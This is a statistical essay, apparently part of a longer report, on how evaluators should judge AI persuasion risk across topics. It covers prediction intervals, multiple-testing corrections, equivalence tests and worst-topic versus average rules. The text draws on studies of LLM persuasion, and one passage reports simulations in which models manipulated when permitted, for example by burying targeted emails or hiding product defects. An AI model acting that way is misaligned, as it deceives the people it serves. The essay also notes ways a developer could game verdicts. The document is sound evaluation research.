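Here SE is the standard error of the pooled average, and t is a multiplier from the t-distribution, where the degrees of freedom are by convention the number of topics minus two. For the ten topics, t is 2.31, tau-squared is 3 and the squared standard error is 1.2, so the interval is 5 ± 2.31 × √(3 + 1.2), or about 0.3 to 9.7.

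The Hartung-Knapp confidence interval for the average of the same data was 2.5 to 7.5. Testing more topics would shrink that interval towards a single point, but the prediction interval would still extend at least about 1.96 tau on either side of the average, because topics differ from one another.

The upper end of 9.7 is just under the invented threshold of 10, but it is only fragile evidence that a new topic would probably stay below the threshold. The formula uses 1.7 for tau and allows for error in that estimate only through a slightly larger multiplier. If tau is really zero, the formula gives 2.8 to 7.2, and if tau is 5.6, it gives −8.6 to 18.6. The hierarchical Bayesian model, with the half-normal prior on tau used for the average, weights the possible values of tau by how well they fit the data. Its 95 per cent prediction interval is about −0.7 to 10.7, which crosses the threshold.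 With only ten topics, this is the safer interval to use for clearing a model.

Both intervals also assume that true effects follow a bell curve. Suppose instead that the AI's true effect is 4 points on nine-tenths of topics and 14 points on the remaining tenth. The mean is 5 and tau is 3, so a bell curve would put 95 per cent of topics between −0.9 and 10.9, but a tenth of topics would be above that range, at 14. The invented data, with nine estimates from 1 to 8 and one at 13, fit this pattern about as well as a bell curve, and ten topics are too few to tell which is right.

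### AI against human persuaders

A real meta-analysis shows how much a small average can hide. In *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel compared large language models (LLMs) with human persuaders. They found seven eligible studies with 17,422 participants and took 12 estimates from them. They put the different outcomes on one scale using Hedges' g, which is the difference between two group means, measured in standard deviations, with a small correction for sample size.

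The pooled g was 0.02, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.048 to 0.093. On a rating scale with a standard deviation of 25 points, the LLMs' advantage is half a point, with an interval from about −1 to 2 points. I-squared was 76 per cent.

The paper says that the confidence interval quantifies "the expected range of true effects", but a confidence interval describes only the average. The expected range is the prediction interval, which the paper leaves out. Its published figures are enough for an approximation:

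1. The confidence interval is 0.141 wide. Dividing by 3.92 gives a standard error of 0.036.
2. If the 12 estimates were equally precise, the total variance of each would be 12 × 0.036², or 0.0155.
3. I-squared attributes 76 per cent of this to real differences, so tau-squared is about 0.0118 and tau about 0.11.
4. With 10 degrees of freedom, t is 2.23. The prediction interval is 0.023 ± 2.23 × √(0.0118 + 0.0013), or about −0.23 to 0.28.

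The estimates differed in precision because their samples ranged from 300 to 4,511 people. Using the sample sizes to approximate each estimate's precision gives a tau of 0.10 and a slightly narrower interval, −0.21 to 0.26. It also reproduces the published I-squared of 76 per cent, which suggests the approximation is close.

On the 25-point scale, the first interval runs from 6 points worse than humans to 7 points better. So even if there is no difference on average, a new study could find that an LLM clearly beats humans, as in AISI's 2026 contests, or that it clearly loses to them.

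In *AutoSynthesis*, Taherinezhad, Maier and colleagues (2026) had a system of AI agents redo the work, from the literature search to the pooling. Maier and Feuerriegel co-wrote both papers. The agents found 20 estimates in eight studies and calculated a pooled g of 0.143, with an interval from 0.059 to 0.226 and an I-squared of 88 per cent. Their question was slightly broader, since it allowed comparisons with any message not written by an LLM, including messages that no person had written. The agents also wrongly included a study that measured which messages people preferred rather than which ones persuaded them.

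Taherinezhad and colleagues consider the two results similar because the averages differ by less than 0.20, a tolerance used in earlier work on reanalysis. That is too loose for a safety verdict. A difference of 0.20 is 5 points on the 25-point scale, half the invented threshold, and only the new average is clearly above zero.

The spread between results also grew, by more than the rise in I-squared from 76 to 88 per cent suggests. By the same rough method as before, tau rises from about 0.11 to 0.18, so the variance between results nearly triples, and the prediction interval becomes −0.24 to 0.53. This second calculation is less reliable because it treats the 20 estimates as independent when several come from the same study.

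### Six coefficients and seven studies

Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel looked for the cause of a large spread between studies using meta-regression, which estimates how the effect changes with features of the studies. The features were the LLM, the format (a single message or a conversation) and the domain (politics, health or other). None was significant on its own. When they put all three into one model, all five coefficients were significant, and the model explained 82 per cent of the variance between studies.

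They warn that this may be overfitting, where a model with too many coefficients fits the noise in its data. Each of the seven studies has a different combination of LLM, format and domain, and the model has six coefficients, counting the intercept. With nearly one coefficient per study, it could come close to reproducing each study's average effect whatever the real causes were.

The coefficients also look unstable. Using a single message instead of a conversation lowered g by 0.05 when format was the only feature in the model, but by 0.49 in the combined model. GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 appeared more persuasive than the newer GPT-4 models. The intercept implies that GPT-4, in conversation about health, would be more persuasive than humans by 0.44, but none of the seven studies tested that combination because all the health studies used single messages.

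The meta-analysis is good evidence that results vary, but weak evidence about why. Its evidence about topics is only indirect, because the studies also differed in almost everything else. Measuring how much topics differ requires experiments that test several topics in the same way.

### How much AI persuasion varies between topics

The 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues are the largest of this kind, with 76,977 people and 707 political issues. The second and third experiments had too few people per position to estimate the effect for any one position precisely, but their 697 positions together could give a good estimate of tau. If the standard error were 6 points for each position and the true tau were 3, the Q-profile interval for tau would be about 2.1 to 3.8, much narrower than the interval from the invented data.

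The main text of the paper reports averages over issues and gives no tau for them. It compares models, training methods and prompts. For example, two versions of GPT-4o had average effects of 8.6 and 11.8 points, and instructing models to use facts and evidence raised their average from 8.3 to 10.6 points. AISI's summary of the study, *How do AI models persuade?*, also lists main findings on training, the amount of information and accuracy, but none on issues. Testing hundreds of issues made the averages more general, but knowing how much the effect differed between those issues would be at least as useful for a safety framework.

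A smaller study provides this missing kind of number. In the second experiment of *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le recruited 6,157 people and tested four models on two issues: lower college tuition for immigrants without legal status, and a $15 federal minimum wage. Each model argued against the participant's existing view, so there were four topics, one for each side of each issue. The table shows the effect on the share of people who took the model's side, in percentage points.

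| Model | For lower tuition | Against lower tuition | For $15 wage | Against $15 wage | Pooled average | Tau |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.4 | 7.1 | 20.1 | 16.2 | 18.7 | 10 |
| GPT-5 | 22.5 | 9.1 | 17.5 | 14.0 | 15.6 | 5 |
| Gemini 3 | 25.2 | 5.2 | 15.2 | 13.4 | 14.7 | 8 |
| Grok 4 | 19.1 | 4.9 | 13.3 | 10.2 | 11.8 | 5 |

The standard errors of the single-topic effects are between 1.5 and 3.9 points, so chance cannot explain a gap like the one between 7.1 and 31.4. I-squared is between 80 and 90 per cent for all four models. The appendix prints values such as "0.9%", but the estimates and standard errors show that these are proportions. Topic mattered more than model. The average effects of the best and worst models differed by 7 points, while every model's effect varied by at least 13 points between topics.

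Four topics are far too few for a useful prediction interval. They leave only two degrees of freedom, which makes t 4.30, so the interval for Claude would run from −30 to 67 percentage points.

Part of this spread may come from the participants, since people who opposed lower tuition heard arguments for it and people who supported it heard arguments against it. Chen, Kalla and Le point out that the larger effects for liberal positions could mean that the models argue those positions better or that conservatives on Prolific are easier to persuade. The cause matters for predicting the effect on a new topic, but it may not matter for a test of capability, since a malicious user would benefit either way.

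The estimated spread also depends on the outcome measure. On the yes-or-no measure, Claude did slightly better arguing for the $15 wage than against it, and the estimated tau for that issue was zero. When the same conversations were scored on the original five-point scale, Claude did much better arguing against, with an effect of 0.70 compared with 0.41, and I-squared was about 90 per cent. A supporter who moves from "strongly agree" to "agree" counts towards the effect on the scale but not on the yes-or-no measure. A framework that sets a threshold for single topics therefore has to specify the outcome measure first.

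Effects on behaviour may vary less between topics. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* describes its first experiment's results as "fairly consistent" across eight petitions. That experiment had 8,000 participants, or about 1,000 per petition. Even with an equal split between treatment and control, the standard error of the effect on each petition's signing rate would be about 3 percentage points, so real differences of a few points between petitions could easily be missed. One result did depend on a single petition. Participants could click up to 100 times to raise money for the organisation behind the petition. Persuasion added 2.3 clicks on average, but this effect was no longer significant when the researchers left out a petition on child poverty.

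### Whether rankings of models carry over

In the study by Chen, Kalla and Le, the size of the effect varied greatly by topic, but the order of the models changed little. Claude came first on three of the four topics and Grok came last on all of them. Rank correlation, which measures this agreement, is 1 when the models rank in the same order on two topics, 0 when the two orders are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. It averages 0.77 across the six pairs of topics in the table.

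Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026), in *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, found almost no agreement between tasks on which models were most manipulative. They tested six models in simulated tasks that included bargaining, a debate before a jury, selling a product and sharing a village fund. For each task, they ranked the models by how much they manipulated when their instructions permitted it. Across the ten pairs of the five main tasks, the rank correlation averaged 0.055 and was negative for four pairs. The most manipulative model in the debates was the least manipulative in the sales task.

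With only six models, the correlation between two unrelated rankings would often be about 0.45 above or below zero. The individual correlations, which range from −0.60 to about 0.55, are therefore weak evidence. The average over ten pairs is better evidence against a strong common ranking, but noise in the rates also pulls it towards zero. In the village game, for example, each model's rate comes from only 18 runs.

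The two studies are probably both right, because they measured different things. Chen, Kalla and Le measured how much models changed people's views, always through a political conversation. Zaman and colleagues used no human participants and mostly measured how models behaved, such as whether they misstated a valuation or hid a product's defects. Their debate task did measure changes in belief, but in simulated jurors. A model's tendency to lie about a product doesn't necessarily predict how persuasively it argues about wages.

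In the debates, the jurors' starting opinions affected the outcome about four times as strongly as the debater's incentives and about eight times as strongly as its instructions. The audience's starting opinions are also one of the best candidates for explaining why topics differ in persuasion trials with people.

A few shared topics may be enough for an evaluator to tell whether a new model is more persuasive than the old one in the same kind of conversation. But the evaluator can't predict from those topics alone how large the new model's effect will be on a different topic, and they provide little evidence about a different kind of task.

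### Why some studies find so little variation

Research on political advertising seems to contradict the idea that topics differ much. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), in *The Small Effects of Political Advertising are Small Regardless of Context*, tested 49 advertisements from the 2016 US presidential campaign in 59 experiments with 34,000 people. They wanted to know whether small average effects hid large effects in particular circumstances. They concluded that the effects were small whatever the message, the sender or the audience. *Errata On Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020)* later corrected eight numbers in the paper without changing its conclusions.

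One likely reason is that when effects are small, the differences between them in points are small too. In the comparison of frontier models, tau was between about a quarter and a little over half of the average effect on both outcome measures. If the same proportion held for advertisements that moved people by an average of 1 point on a 100-point scale, tau would be about half a point at most. The 59 experiments had about 580 people each, so if the standard deviation is 25 points, the standard error is about 2 points. With experiments of that size, a tau of half a point would rarely be distinguishable from zero. Small variation between advertisements is therefore compatible with large variation between AI conversations, whose average effects are several times bigger.

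The advertisements were also more alike than a typical set of topics. All concerned one presidential race, and most voters already knew a lot about the candidates. Coppock and colleagues kept the sampling, design, questions and analysis the same for eight months, which removed many of the differences that inflate the spread of results in a meta-analysis.

Research on party cues, which tell people where their party stands on a policy, found something closer to the AI results. Tappin (2023), in *Estimating the Between-Issue Variation in Party Elite Cue Effects*, noted that the size of a cue's effect varies substantially between studies and set out to measure how much it varies between issues. Tappin is also a lead author of the 707-issue study of AI.

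Tappin and McKay (2026), in *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information*, tested two possible reasons why party cues work much better in some contexts than in others. In two large experiments, giving people information about a policy weakened the cue's influence, while getting them to think harder did not. If AI persuasion works similarly, it should have larger effects on obscure policies than on famous candidates, which fits the contrast with campaign advertising. The analogy is only partial, because a cue substitutes for information, whereas the most persuasive AI conversations supply a lot of it.

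Starting opinions also matter, but their influence depends on the outcome measured. In the petition experiments, the AI changed attitudes mostly among people who did not already support the cause, but it increased signing mostly among people who did. An unpopular cause could therefore show a large effect on attitudes and a small one on behaviour, while a popular cause could show the opposite. A list of only moderately supported topics would miss much of this variation.

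The method of persuasion can also affect how much topics differ. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) tested conversations with chatbots that defied what people expected of each party. Disagreement from the participant's own side reduced polarisation only on contentious topics outside economics, while agreement from the other side reduced it on all topics. This analysis was exploratory, but it suggests that an estimate of tau applies to a particular method of persuasion as well as a particular set of topics, so an evaluator who changes the prompt may need to measure tau again.

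Of these explanations, the size of the average effect matters most directly for a threshold. If tau is half the average, the range that covers 95 per cent of topics extends to about twice the average. A model that averages 5 points would then have a true effect of about 10 points, the invented threshold, on its few most persuasive topics.

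## Testing many topics at once: false alarms and missed dangers

If a model's effect varies between topics, an evaluator will want a result for each topic as well as the average. The obvious way to get one is to run a separate significance test on every topic. But the more tests an evaluator runs, the greater the chance that at least one of them gives a false positive, a problem known as multiplicity. Suppose that a model has no effect on any of ten topics. Each test at the 5 per cent level has a 95 per cent chance of correctly finding nothing, so the chance of at least one false positive is

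1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

An evaluator who treated a statistically significant result on any topic as a warning sign would raise a false alarm about a completely unpersuasive model 40% of the time.

### Correcting ten tests against zero

In the invented data, three topics (H, I and J) differ significantly from zero without any correction, with effects of 6, 8 and 13 points. Statisticians have several ways to make each test stricter to account for the number of tests. Three common ones either start by ranking the p-values from smallest to largest or give the same result if the analyst ranks them first.

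| Rank | Topic | p-value | Bonferroni cut-off | Holm cut-off | Benjamini-Hochberg cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | J | 0.00001 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 2 | I | 0.0077 | 0.005 | 0.0056 | 0.010 |
| 3 | H | 0.046 | 0.005 | 0.0063 | 0.015 |
| 4 | F | 0.096 | 0.005 | 0.0071 | 0.020 |

The Bonferroni method divides the 5 per cent by the number of tests, which gives a cut-off of 0.005 for every topic. Only topic J has a p-value below it.

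Holm's method begins with the same cut-off for the smallest p-value. If that result is significant, the analyst divides the 5 per cent by nine for the next one, then by eight, and stops at the first failure. Topic J passes, but Topic I's p-value of 0.0077 is just above its cut-off of 0.0056, so the analyst stops and again flags one topic.

The Benjamini-Hochberg method sets each topic's cut-off by multiplying 5 per cent by the topic's rank and dividing by ten. The analyst finds the topic furthest down the ranking whose p-value is within its cut-off, then flags that topic and all those above it. Topic I is within its cut-off of 0.010 and no topic below it qualifies, so the method flags topics I and J.

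The methods differ because they control different errors. Bonferroni and Holm limit the chance of even one false positive among all the tests to 5 per cent. Both remain valid when the estimates are correlated, as when several topics share a control group. Holm never flags fewer topics than Bonferroni, so Bonferroni has little advantage except simplicity. Benjamini-Hochberg limits the false discovery rate, the expected proportion of false positives among the flagged results, so a long list of findings may include an occasional mistake. Its basic version assumes that the tests are independent or have certain kinds of correlation.

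*Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons* (Gelman, Hill and Yajima, 2009) gives a real example from a programme for premature and low-birth-weight babies at eight sites. Without correction for multiple comparisons, the programme's effect was statistically significant at seven sites. A Bonferroni correction reduced the number to five, and a false-discovery-rate procedure reduced it to six.

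Every correction increases the chance of missing a real effect. With a standard error of 3 points, an uncorrected test would detect a true effect of 5 points about 39 per cent of the time, but a Bonferroni-corrected test would detect it only 13 per cent of the time. The Bonferroni test would miss a true effect of 10 points, exactly at the invented risk threshold, 30 per cent of the time, compared with 8 per cent for the uncorrected test.

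Under Bonferroni, whether a topic's result is significant also depends on how many topics the evaluator tested. Topic I would be significant in a study of six topics but not in a study of seven. A developer could therefore make a worrying result non-significant by adding harmless topics.

Correcting for the number of topics tested makes real effects easier to miss, which is a bad property for a warning system. A drug company that tests ten outcomes has ten chances to claim that a useless drug works, so a stricter test protects patients. But when an evaluator is looking for danger, a false positive leads to unnecessary safeguards or a second study, while a missed effect may leave people exposed. Corrections make sense if the evaluator wants to name particular topics on which the model is persuasive, but they are a poor way to decide whether to investigate further.

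### Zero is the wrong benchmark

All these tests compare the effect with zero, but the threshold is 10 points. Topic J's estimate is more than four standard errors above zero and only one above 10:

(13 − 10) / 3 = 1

If J's true effect were exactly 10, an estimate of 13 or more would occur about 16 per cent of the time. So none of the ten topics has an effect significantly above the threshold, even without a correction for multiple testing. J's tiny p-value is strong evidence that the model has some effect on that topic, but weak evidence that the effect is dangerous.

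Drug regulators sometimes set the benchmark above zero for a similar reason. According to the US Food and Drug Administration's guidance *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022), some vaccine trials have to show an effect at least as large as the smallest benefit that would matter.

An evaluator can look for proof that the effect is above the threshold of 10, or for proof that it is below. Failing to prove that the effect is above 10 does not prove that it is below. J fails both tests because its interval extends well to either side of the threshold.

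### Why "no significant difference" does not show safety

A safety claim needs the second kind of proof, because a non-significant result may only mean that the study was small. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* reports that researchers still routinely describe such results as "no effect", and the FDA's guidance warns against this mistake.

Researchers use equivalence testing to show that an effect is too small to matter, because no test can show that it is exactly zero. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) explains the usual procedure, which consists of two one-sided tests. The researcher first sets an upper and a lower limit at the smallest effect of interest in each direction. One test checks whether effects at or above the upper limit can be rejected, and the other does the same for effects at or below the lower limit. If both ranges are rejected, the researcher can treat the effect as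 practically negligible.

A safety evaluator usually needs only the upper test. The starting assumption is that the true effect is 10 points or more, and the evaluator drops it only if the estimate is far enough below 10. At the 5 per cent level, "far enough" means 1.645 standard errors:

10 − 1.645 × 3 ≈ 5.1

Topics A to G pass because their estimates are 5 or less, while H, I and J fail. This test is the same as requiring the upper end of a 90 per cent interval to be below 10. Using a 95 per cent interval would be slightly stricter, and F and G would fail. The US convention for generic drugs also uses a 90 per cent interval. The interval for the ratio of the generic's average measurements to the original's has to lie within 80 to 125 per cent.

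The lower test matters if a model might backfire. When told to promote conspiracy theories, GPT-5.2 lowered belief in them by 14 points. An evaluator would count this as a pass unless they tested for large effects in both directions.

A smaller study makes the AI look safer when each topic is tested against zero, but less safe when each is tested against 10 points. With 35 people per group and the same ten estimates, the standard error would be about 6 points. The number of topics that differ significantly from zero would fall from three to one, and the number that pass the test against 10 points would fall from seven to none.

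Google DeepMind found "no significant uplift versus prior models" for Gemini 3 Pro. To claim equivalence, the company would need to set a margin and rule out any larger increase. If Gemini 3 Pro and a prior model each in fact change the minds of half the people who talk to them, a study would need about 420 people per model to have a 90 per cent chance of ruling out an odds ratio of 1.5 between them, and about 2,060 per model to have the same chance of ruling out 1.2.

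The result depends on the margin, which statistics alone cannot supply. *Making 'null effects' informative* gives an example from back pain research, where patients rate their pain on a 100-millimetre line. The smallest difference that matters is 9 millimetres, because patients start to say they feel "slightly better" rather than the same at roughly that point. Persuasion research has no comparable reference point for harm, so a developer that sets a 10-point threshold should explain what a malicious user could do at 10 points but not at 5.

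### Requiring every topic to pass

With seven passes and three failures, the evaluator needs a rule for judging the model as a whole. One cautious rule, which statisticians call an intersection-union test, is to clear the model only if every topic passes. Berger worked out the test's properties for manufactured goods in *Multiparameter Hypothesis Testing and Acceptance Sampling* (1980), a report that became a journal article in 1982. In one example, a buyer wants to reject upholstery fabric that fails any of the separate standards for strength, colourfastness and fire resistance.

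Berger proved that each test can use the full 5 per cent level, with no correction for the number of tests. If at least one topic has a true effect of 10 points or more, clearing the model would be a mistake. The evaluator makes that mistake only if all ten topics pass, including the dangerous one. That topic has at most a 5 per cent chance of passing its own test, and requiring the other nine to pass as well cannot make the mistake more likely.

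The chance of a mistake is highest when one topic is exactly at the threshold and the others are far below it, because the others then almost always pass. If two independent topics are both at the threshold of 10, the chance that both pass is only 0.25 per cent.

The name "intersection-union test" comes from set theory. The model is dangerous if any topic is over the threshold, which is a union of possibilities, and the evaluator clears it only if it passes on every topic, which is an intersection. A rule that raises the alarm if *any* topic is significant has the opposite structure, called a union-intersection test, and does need a correction. Some readers confused the two names in a discussion of Berger's work, and Berger corrected them in *Roger Berger on Stephen Senn’s “Blood Simple” with a response by Senn* (2014).

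This protection also means that the evaluator will often fail to clear a safe model. Suppose the true effect is 5 points, half the threshold, on all ten topics. With 139 people per group, each topic has about a 51 per cent chance of passing. The chance that all ten pass and the model is cleared is 0.51 to the tenth power, or about 0.1 per cent.

More people would solve this. For a 90 per cent chance that all ten topics pass, each needs a 99 per cent chance, because 0.9 is about 0.99¹⁰. The gap of 5 points between the true effect and the threshold then has to be 3.95 standard errors: 1.645 for the test, plus 2.31 to make a pass almost certain. This gives a standard error of 1.26 points and

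n = 2 × 25² / 1.26² ≈ 782 people per group

(using the unrounded standard error). The next table repeats the calculation for other numbers of topics, always with a true effect of 5.

| Topics | People per group, per topic | Total people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 429 | 858 |
| 10 | 782 | 15,640 |
| 20 | 884 | 35,360 |
| 40 | 984 | 78,720 |

As topics are added, the number of participants needed per topic rises slowly, so the total grows slightly faster than the number of topics. Testing forty topics would take almost as many participants as AISI's team reports for two years of work.

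These figures are also optimistic because true effects vary. A single topic with a true effect of 8 points would need about 2,700 people per group for a 90 per cent chance of passing, since the gap is only 2 points. Evaluators could assign more people to the topics that a pilot study found most persuasive.

The FDA treats drug trials in much the same way. For a burn treatment, a company might claim success if wounds close faster or if scars are smaller. Each outcome adds another chance of a false claim, so the FDA requires a correction. With ten independent outcomes and no correction, the chance of falsely finding a benefit would be about 22 per cent. This is lower than the 40 per cent for persuasion topics because the FDA counts only errors in the drug's favour, which have a 2.5 per cent chance for each outcome.

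A migraine drug may instead have to reduce both pain and the patient's most bothersome other symptom. The FDA calls these co-primary endpoints and requires no correction, since the drug must succeed on both. It does warn that this requirement reduces power. If a trial has an 80 per cent chance of success on each of two independent outcomes, it has only a 64 per cent chance of success on both. The FDA therefore advises careful thought before using more than two co-primary endpoints, far fewer than the ten topics a safety evaluator might require to pass.

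Loosening the individual tests to make up for the lost power would clear too many models that are dangerous on only one topic. If all ten topics were exactly at the threshold, the evaluator could let each pass 74 per cent of the time and still wrongly clear the model only 5 per cent of the time, because 0.74¹⁰ is about 0.05. But a model with one topic at the threshold and nine harmless ones would be cleared 74 per cent of the time. The FDA rejects even a small loosening for co-primary endpoints, from 5 per cent to 6 or 7, because it needs a reliable result on each one.

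Liu and Berger (1993), in *Uniformly More Powerful, One-Sided Tests for Hypotheses About Linear Inequalities*, constructed a test for problems of this kind that gains some power over the simple rule without raising the maximum error rate. But it follows from Berger's earlier report that, for independent trials like the invented ones, the simple rule is already the most powerful test that never penalises better results. A more powerful test must therefore sometimes clear one model and fail another whose estimates are all as low or lower. Such a verdict would be hard to defend in public, so the simple rule is the better choice.

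None of this shows that 5 per cent is the right level. Lindley (1998), in *Decision Analysis and Bioequivalence Trials*, argued that judging two drugs equivalent is a decision as well as an inference, and that weighing the losses from each error can give a very different answer from a significance test. The same reasoning applies to clearing a model. If the evidence leaves a 5 per cent probability that the model is over the threshold, clearing it minimises the expected loss only if a wrong clearance is less than 19 times as bad as unnecessary safeguards. A developer that thinks a wrong clearance would be worse than that should demand stronger evidence.

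### Do hierarchical models remove the problem?

Gelman, Hill and Yajima reject the usual corrections for multiple comparisons in most social research. They doubt that any true effect is exactly zero, so they worry less about false positives than about getting an effect's direction or size badly wrong. A correction widens each estimate's interval without changing the estimate. They prefer a hierarchical model, which pulls noisy estimates towards the average and so makes exaggerated differences less likely.

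Simulations based on coaching for a US college entrance exam in eight schools compared an ordinary analysis with a hierarchical model. The schools' true effects had a standard deviation of only 5 points, while the standard errors of the estimates ranged from 9 to 18. Across the 28 possible pairs of schools, the ordinary analysis found at least one significant difference in 47 per cent of simulations, and only 63 per cent of its significant differences had the right direction. The hierarchical model found at least one in 5 per cent of simulations, and 89 per cent of its significant differences had the right direction.

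A formula from Gelman and colleagues shows how the model does this. When two topics have the same standard error, pooling multiplies the z-score for the difference between them (its size in standard errors) by

1 / √(1 + SE²/tau²)

In the invented data, topic J is 12 points above topic A. The standard error of the difference is 3 × √2, or 4.2 points, which gives a z-score of 2.8. That looks significant, but J and A are the most extreme of the 45 pairs of topics an evaluator could choose. With a tau-squared of 3, the multiplier is one half, which reduces the z-score to 1.4, and no separate correction is necessary.

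This argument is strong when the evaluator wants to compare topics or estimate all their effects. It is weaker when the verdict depends on whether one topic is above a fixed line, because the answer then depends heavily on the assumed spread of effects across topics. If every effect was equally plausible beforehand, J's estimate alone implies an 84 per cent probability that its true effect is above 10 points. The hierarchical model used earlier for the average, with a prior scale of 5 points for tau, reduces J's probability to about 16 per cent, and topic I's falls to about 3 per cent. If passing requires a probability below 5 per cent, nine topics would now pass and J would still fail.

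If the prior has a scale of 1 point instead of 5, J's probability falls to about 1 per cent and all ten topics pass. The verdict would depend on the choice of prior, as with the average over three domains.

The model also treats the topics as exchangeable, meaning nobody had a reason beforehand to expect a larger effect on one than on another. If nine topics were tax policies and J were a fraudulent investment, there would be such a reason, and pulling J's estimate towards the others could hide the danger the evaluator was looking for. Gelman and colleagues say the model should include such information, but admit that this can be difficult in more complicated studies.

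For a safety verdict, a hierarchical model is a good replacement for the Bonferroni correction, but the evaluator still has to rule out a dangerous effect. An evaluator who uses such a model should publish each topic's probability of a dangerous effect under several priors, alongside the unpooled estimates, even though the largest of ten noisy estimates tends to be too high.

### Outcomes, countries and prompts

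Topics are only one source of multiple comparisons. Akbulut and colleagues compared Gemini 3 Pro with the cards on four outcomes, with two prompts, in three domains, which makes 24 comparisons. Splitting them by country would make 72, and if the model had no effect anywhere, about 3.6 of them would be significant at the 5% level by chance. Repeating the study for each new model adds more comparisons.

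The researchers used Benjamini-Hochberg to adjust the p-values from their comparisons of conditions. On health, the model under explicit steering changed more people's minds than the cards did, with an adjusted p-value of 0.035. The published counts give an unadjusted value of about 0.006, which is significant under Benjamini-Hochberg but would miss the Bonferroni threshold of 0.002 for 24 comparisons. The researchers left the correlations between individual manipulative tactics and people's responses uncorrected and described them as exploratory, which is reasonable as long as nobody bases a verdict on them.

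Before clearing a model, the evaluator has to work out how the tests combine. A malicious user can choose whichever prompt works best, so the model should have to pass with every prompt, and no correction for multiple tests is then needed. The same is true of countries if a framework is meant to protect people in all of them.

Under Google's definition, a model reaches the critical level only if it substantially changes both beliefs and behaviour. An evaluator could clear it in a given context by ruling out a large effect on either one, but this gives a dangerous model two chances to pass. With two independent tests at the 5 per cent significance level, the chance of wrongly clearing it could be as high as 9.75 per cent, so each test should use 2.5 per cent.

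## The worst topic or the average: which should decide

A safety framework can compare its risk threshold with a model's pooled average effect (an average rule) or with the model's largest effect on any single topic (a worst-topic rule). In the invented data, the average is 5 points and the largest estimate, on topic J, is 13, so the model exceeds the threshold of 10 only under the worst-topic rule. The choice of rule depends partly on who might misuse the model and how freely they can choose what to argue for, and partly on how reliable the largest of ten noisy estimates is.

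### The case for the worst topic

A fraudster only needs a model that is persuasive about one topic. If a model moves people by 13 points towards a bogus investment and by 3 points on the pension age, the fraudster will use it to sell the investment. The average of the two effects, 8 points, would matter only to someone who chose between the topics at random.

Serious harm may also be possible in only a few contexts, as Google's definition of its critical level allows. An average over all tasks can hide such a pattern, as the simulations of Zaman and colleagues show. In one task, each model sorted an email inbox under secret instructions to bury messages on a particular subject, such as billing complaints. Claude almost never did so, even when its instructions explicitly permitted manipulation. With the same permission, four of the other five models mishandled the targeted messages much more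 often than other messages. Yet in the debate, sales and committee tasks, Claude's rate of manipulation was in the middle of the group. Nobody was persuaded in these simulations, so they support the argument only by analogy.

An average also depends on which topics are tested. Suppose a model has a true effect of 12 points on each of ten contested topics. A developer could add ten topics on which nearly everyone already agrees with the model's position, so there is almost no one left to persuade. If the effect on those is zero, the average falls from 12 to 6, and the model drops below the threshold without having changed. The largest effect would still be 12, because adding topics cannot lower a maximum.

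### The case for the average

The largest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high, even if every trial is unbiased. This is known as the winner's curse. A topic can rank first because the AI is especially persuasive on it, because its trial happened to overestimate the effect, or both.

Suppose that the true effect is exactly 5 points on every topic, with a standard error of 3. A single estimate exceeds 10 about 4.8 per cent of the time. The chance that at least one of ten does so is

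1 − 0.952¹⁰ ≈ 0.39

A raw worst-topic rule, which compares the largest estimate with the threshold, would therefore put this model over the threshold in 39 per cent of evaluations, although its true effect is half the threshold on every topic. This error rate rises as the evaluator tests more topics.

| Topics tested | Largest estimate, on average | Chance that it exceeds 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 5% |
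| 10 | 9.6 | 39% |
| 20 | 10.6 | 62% |
| 40 | 11.5 | 86% |

The table assumes 278 people per topic. If the evaluator instead spread the original 2,780 people over forty topics, the standard error would be about 6 points, the largest estimate would average 18 points, and the model would almost always fail. Under this rule, developers would do best to test very few topics, when a safety framework should encourage them to test many. Testing four times as many people on each of the ten topics would nearly eliminate the problem, because it would halve the standard error and cut the chance of a false alarm from 39 per cent to less than 1.

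*Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2023) measured the winner's curse in simulations based on JOBSTART, a randomised trial of job training for high-school dropouts at 13 US sites in the 1980s. Twelve sites had small, statistically insignificant effects on earnings, while the Center for Employment Training in San Jose raised earnings by more than $6,500 over two years. The researchers simulated sites whose true effects differed by a realistic amount and selected the site with the highest estimate each time. That estimate was too high in nearly 90 per cent of simulations, typically by almost $2,000. The usual 95 per cent confidence interval contained the site's true effect only about 80 per cent of the time.

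Even without noise, the maximum grows with the number of topics. If true effects follow a bell curve with a mean of 5 points and a tau of 1.7, the largest true effect averages 7.7 points among ten topics and 10.3 among 500. An evaluator with perfect measurements could therefore pass this model on a short list of topics and fail it on a long one. The effect on "the worst topic" is undefined until a framework states which topics it covers.

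The average has no such problem and is much more precise, because it uses every participant. In the invented data, its standard error is 1.1 points, compared with 3 for topic J. It also works well for comparing models when their ranking is similar across topics. In the first experiment in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, the average effect of four models was 20.3 percentage points on immigration and 13.6 on the minimum wage, and Claude Sonnet 4 was the most persuasive on both. But a model can be the most persuasive on every topic without being dangerous on every topic. If the threshold were 18 points, the four models' average effect would exceed it on immigration but not on the minimum wage, and the mean of the two effects, 17, would fall below it.

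### Shrinking the largest estimate

If noise inflates the largest estimate, an analyst can try to take the noise out. Shrinkage pulls each topic's estimate towards the pooled average, and pulls harder when the estimate is noisier:

shrunken estimate = average + tau² / (tau² + SE²) × (estimate − average)

Each topic keeps a fraction of its distance from the average equal to I-squared, which is 25 per cent in the invented data. Topic J's estimate therefore falls from 8 points above the average to 2 points above it, at 7.

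The remaining uncertainty about J's true effect has a standard deviation of

√(tau² × SE² / (tau² + SE²)) = √(3 × 9 / 12) = 1.5 points

The threshold of 10 is two of these standard deviations above 7, so there is about a 2 per cent chance that J's true effect exceeds it. Based on J's estimate alone, the chance would be 84 per cent.

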